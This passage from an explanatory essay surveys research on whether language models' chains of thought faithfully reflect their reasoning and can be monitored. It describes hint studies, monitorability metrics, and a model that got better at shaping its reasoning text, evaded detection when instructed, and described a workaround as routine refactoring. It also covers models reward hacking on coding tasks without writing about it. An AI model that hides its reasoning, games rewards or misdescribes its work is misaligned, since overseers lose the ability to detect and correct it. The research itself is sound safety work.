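The format alone accounts for most of the change in the second row. The result in the third row depends on using separate contexts for the sub-questions. When the model wrote its sub-questions in one context, which still contained the user's wrong suggestion, it lost even more accuracy than with an ordinary chain. With separate contexts, the calls that looked up the dates did not include the suggestion, but the final call did, which probably explains the remaining fall of 9.2 points.

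A changed answer is an imperfect sign of faithfulness. It shows that the answer depended on the text, but a final call given only a list of short answers may also be worse at spotting errors. Even with separate contexts, about two-thirds of the answers stayed the same. In another test, every worked example in the prompt had A as its correct answer, and this biased the three methods about equally.

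Isolation also lowered accuracy. The model got 79.7 per cent right with worked examples but no written reasoning, so separate contexts kept only about a third of the benefit of an ordinary chain. Some calls received sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes asked these again without fixing them.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues explicitly link their work to amplification, citing the 2018 paper by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, Stuhlmüller's account of factored cognition, and the work of Reppert and colleagues. They present greater faithfulness as a further benefit of a technique that others had used to improve performance.

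*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) later tested whether splitting a question has a different benefit, helping a model admit that it doesn't know the answer. In one part of the test, a model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) split up 120 questions, and the researchers judged 103 of the splits valid. Models can therefore do much of the splitting themselves. But the main evidence that separate contexts improve faithfulness is still the 2023 experiment, which used one early model and four collections of questions.

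### Working memory or commentary

Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, usually in one continuous text. Depending on the task, this text either is the computation or only accompanies it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why.

Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Later tokens can use the results of earlier ones, but information can move from a higher layer to a lower one only if the model writes a token and then reads it back. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

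Other tasks need only one pass through the layers, and *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) develops a theory of which tasks these are. Sorting messages into categories is a typical example, and erasing the chain there should not hurt the model's performance. A model may still write out its reasoning on such a task, but the text is then a commentary that the answer does not depend on. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so, and trust the second less.

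| | Trace of an amplified system | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to the computation | Calls affect one another only through the stored messages | Long reasoning must pass through the text, but short reasoning can bypass it |
| What it leaves out | What happens inside each call | What happens inside the network, which on an easy task may be everything that matters |
| How training can change it | It can alter the messages that model workers write, and distillation discards the tree | It can alter the text, even when developers reward only the final answer |
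| Who reads it | Workers inside the system, through a pointer | Usually a second model outside the system, and sometimes people |

When a language model generates a token, it can draw on its internal results for earlier tokens as well as on the words themselves. Ought's workers have no access to each other's unwritten thinking, so a token is not equivalent to a very short call with a one-word reply.

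The two kinds of record also arose for different reasons. Ought broke reasoning into steps so that people could supervise it. Developers had models write out their reasoning because it helped them solve more problems, and monitoring became possible as a side effect. The main text of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* doesn't mention amplification or Ought, although its authors include Barnes, Irving and Shlegeris, who had all worked on amplification or debate. The paper suggests that a monitor might question the agent it is watching, much as a worker in Christiano's ALBA could question @1. It doesn't cite ALBA for the idea, so the idea doesn't seem to come from there.

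### Hints that models use but don't mention

Researchers can test faithfulness only when they know something about what caused an answer. Anthropic's researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switches to A when the hint is included, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

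In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 would mention hints that had influenced them. According to the summary in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), both models often failed to do so, and they acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25 per cent of the time.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar test in which R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent in Anthropic's study. The later study used more explicit hints, and its judge counted more kinds of statements as acknowledgements. The company serving the model may also have updated it. Neither figure is a fixed property of R1, since changes like these can produce a gap of 36 points. In both studies, R1 still failed to acknowledge the hint in at least a quarter of the answers the hint had influenced.

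Someone who sees only the final answer learns even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also reports a keyword analysis of open-weight reasoning models, in which 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers referred to hints. The first figure may overstate how often models admitted using a hint, because a keyword may show only that the model noticed it.

Researchers disagree about what it means when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Suppose a pupil hears that the answer is 12, finds a correct proof of it, and writes down only the proof. Every line is true and supports the answer, but a teacher can't tell from the proof whether the pupil had help.

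An omission from a chain of thought can therefore matter as much to a monitor as a false statement. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of the model's computation. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought regarded them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

### Hard tasks and the text they require

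The hints in Anthropic's tests were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything. The best reply to the results is that dangerous behaviour, such as planning sabotage, will usually take more thought, which has to appear in the text. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this reply by making the hints harder.

METR used difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so that a model could not get them right by guessing. It kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, and added one of 131 clues. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin sentence and adding 4,002. METR also measured how well each model could decode each clue without writing anything. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 1 per cent or less, METR classed the clue as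 requiring a chain of thought.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 produced 21,272 runs with clues of this kind. METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps of its reasoning nor mentioned the clue. Doing either was enough to meet METR's standard, which is looser than Anthropic's. When METR counted only runs in which the model acknowledged using a clue, the models were unreliable even on hard clues. They often wrote out the steps of working through the clue without acknowledging what it was.

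A second test is closer to what a monitor has to do. OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the chain of thought and the output, but not the clue, and judged whether the model being tested had really solved the problem. It caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of the others. It did almost as well on clues that needed no written reasoning, perhaps because a correct answer with no real solution behind it looks suspicious.

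Such a detector could still raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If one run in 1,000 involved cheating, it would flag about 38 honest runs for every dishonest one. METR also had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, so their behaviour may not match what a model would do of its own accord.

Stronger counter-evidence comes from Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. One of their tasks was to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. They ran the small model Qwen3-8B 1,000 times on a case with a given fact in the prompt and 1,000 times without it, and repeated this to avoid selecting chance results. If p₁ is the rate of correct diagnoses with the fact and p₀ the rate without it, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

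R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose the model is right half the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Then R is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20 per cent. If the patient's sex is part of the written reasoning for only 2 per cent of the correct answers, the monitorability score is 0.02 / 0.2, or 0.1. A score below 1 means the influence appears in the written reasoning less often than it must have occurred.

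The researchers then kept only cases where the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought, so the text couldn't be a justification for an answer the model had already reached. Even so, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers, and a clinical fact called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. The chains almost never reported either influence. Sex can be good evidence for a diagnosis, so using it isn't a fault, but a monitor looking for hidden influences would have missed its influence here.

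Perhaps the model needed the text for other parts of the problem and considered the patient's sex only at the end. To check this, Bürger and colleagues took chains written without the fact and inserted it just before the model answered. This produced only about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence must therefore have worked through the reasoning itself, even though the fact was not stated there.

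These results can be consistent with METR's. Decoding METR's harder clues takes a series of steps devoted to the clue, whereas a patient's sex might slightly change the emphasis of many steps about something else. Bürger and colleagues expect a behaviour to become monitorable in the text when it needs enough consecutive steps of its own, though they haven't tested this. They studied only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. On present evidence, the argument from hard tasks is convincing for plans that a model has to work out, but weak for biases that can affect its answer without being worked out.

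Separate contexts might help with biases. Designers of an amplified system could put the patient's sex behind a pointer, and the trace would show which calls had opened it or received a message that depended on it. This would narrow the search for bias, but one of those calls could still be biased without the trace showing it, and the diagnosis might suffer if too few calls could use the patient's sex.

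### How training can change the text

Ought wanted people to supervise each step, but researchers who monitor chains of thought often advise developers not to reward a model for how its reasoning looks.

The advice draws on a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. As Bürger and colleagues describe it, monitors that read the reasoning of leading models reliably caught them exploiting flaws in coding tasks to earn undeserved rewards. Developers could use such a monitor in training and penalise each bad thought it found. A model could avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, but also by cheating without writing about it. Citing the OpenAI study, Korbak and colleagues warn that such training might make the text a less faithful account of how the model decides.

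The pressure can also be indirect. Rewarding polite and harmless answers may change the reasoning too, because the same network writes both. People who rate answers may see the reasoning and let it affect their ratings. Developers may use a monitor to find and fix loopholes in training tasks, and over several rounds this could favour models whose cheating the monitor doesn't notice. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that the chain can accidentally leak into the grading, and that badly specified rewards are another cause.

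Despite their reservations, Korbak and colleagues think supervising reasoning could make models reason more safely and help people oversee tasks whose results are hard to judge, which was also Ought's aim. They suggest that developers might accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. In Ought's design, a worker who writes a good-looking step but relies on other reasoning can't pass that reasoning along unseen, so rewarding good steps affects the actual computation more directly than it does in a chain of thought. This protection is incomplete if the workers are models, because they could learn to write messages that look sound to a supervisor but mean something else to other workers.

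### Measuring monitorability

Researchers needed a standard way to tell whether monitorability was changing, so Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of evaluations in which one model performs a task and a second, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the three types of evaluation.

| Type | What the monitor must work out | Example |
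|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the prompt affected the answer | Did a hint influence the model? |
| Process | Which steps the model took | Which theorem did it use to solve a problem? |
| Outcome property | Whether the result has some property | Did the model cheat on a coding task? |

The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of true cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

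In the intervention tests, researchers who select questions on which a hint seemed to have a large effect will also select some where the effect was due to chance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which another developer applies the public tests, describes how to avoid this by selecting questions with one set of responses and calculating the score with another. The developer's model, Beam, matched GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tasks.

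Other proposals measure the text with less work or look at more than the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model rate whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether it covers the steps needed to reach the answer. These ratings could show when reasoning becomes harder to read, but the model may not have used the argument it wrote, even if that argument is clear and complete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as dependent on five conditions, in order, that must all hold, and proposes that developers report an indicator for each. When several indicators show trouble, monitoring first failed at the earliest broken condition.

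### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a decrease in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. The system card compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using monitors that had access to different parts of each run.

| What the monitor could see | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
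|---|---|
| The chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions and final answers | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decrease came from shorter chains that left out the evidence a monitor needed, and Astra also produced more empty or nearly empty chains. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of the same length. This fits the argument about necessity, since a model that can do more without writing has less reason to write. OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models when it wasn't allowed to reason first. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggested that the length of the tasks it could do this way might have grown about tenfold.

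Chain length doesn't explain everything. In a test on health questions, adding a patient's opinion to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but even its long chains gave reasons that seemed independent of the opinion. The patient's sex had a similar unstated influence in the thyroid experiment, but Astra is a leading model. In some coding tests, Astra described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

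Astra was also much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, against 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one example, it filled its chain with a description of a sunlit desk, as instructed, and then answered a trivia question correctly, although the description played no visible part in finding the answer.

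OpenAI treats this control as an early warning that a model might learn to hide its reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship varied with the instruction and the monitorability test. A rise in control is therefore a reason to test monitorability, but can't replace the test. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI directly told it to, though OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide reasoning a task required.

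The cause of the change is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training, and quite confident that architectural changes don't explain the increase in control. It found that the increase coincided with Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used a looped Transformer, a design that runs text through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. This lets a network do more steps of computation in a row without writing anything. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. A year earlier, Korbak and colleagues had warned that new architectures could make models' reasoning harder to monitor.

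OpenAI released Astra because its other tests suggested that the model was less likely to misbehave. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Astra's less informative reasoning could explain some of this difference, since the kind of monitor OpenAI uses in production reads the chain of thought as well as the actions. But a monitor can detect some misbehaviour, such as deleting somebody's files, from the actions alone, and monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. The comparison is less certain for failures such as deliberately doing poor research, where the actions look the same as an honest mistake.

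The scores also depend on which model reads the chain of thought. OpenAI's monitor in these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes lost track of the order of events in a long chain or treated an abandoned shortcut as cheating. Like the errors of METR's analysis agents, these are mistakes in reading a record, so a better monitor could raise the score without any change in the model that wrote the text.

### Reading what the text omits

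The remaining option is to examine the network's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. A simple tool called a probe learns to predict something from these numbers, such as which answer the model will give. Researchers can check that prediction against the answer the model eventually gives. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes a 2026 study, *Reasoning Theater*, which used probes to show that models may settle on an answer early and go on writing as if they were still deciding.

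Probes could also address a limitation of the thyroid experiment. Bürger and colleagues ran a model with and without a fact, which let them estimate how many of its answers the fact had influenced, but not which ones. They suggest that future interpretability methods might measure a fact's influence in a single chain of thought. Someone investigating one suspicious decision would need this evidence.

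OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's activations. It also mentions confessions, in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. It says it won't accept further loss of monitoring beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

A more ambitious method trains a language model to describe its own or another model's activations in words. A reader could then ask about reasoning that the model did not write down, much as Ought's workers could ask about the tree behind a pointer. The answers are hard to check, because an explanation can sound right without matching the activations, just as a chain of thought can.

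Researchers can test an explainer by giving a model a secret that they know and the text doesn't state. Suppose an explainer with access to the model's activations names the secret in 80 cases out of 100, but a reader who sees only the text guesses it in 60. Access to the activations then accounts for at most 20 more correct answers than the text alone, so the 80 per cent figure would exaggerate what the explainer learned from them. Success would still only show that the explainer can find the sort of secret researchers know how to plant. A model's real reasons for a decision may be harder to put into words, and researchers don't have the correct answers to check those explanations against.
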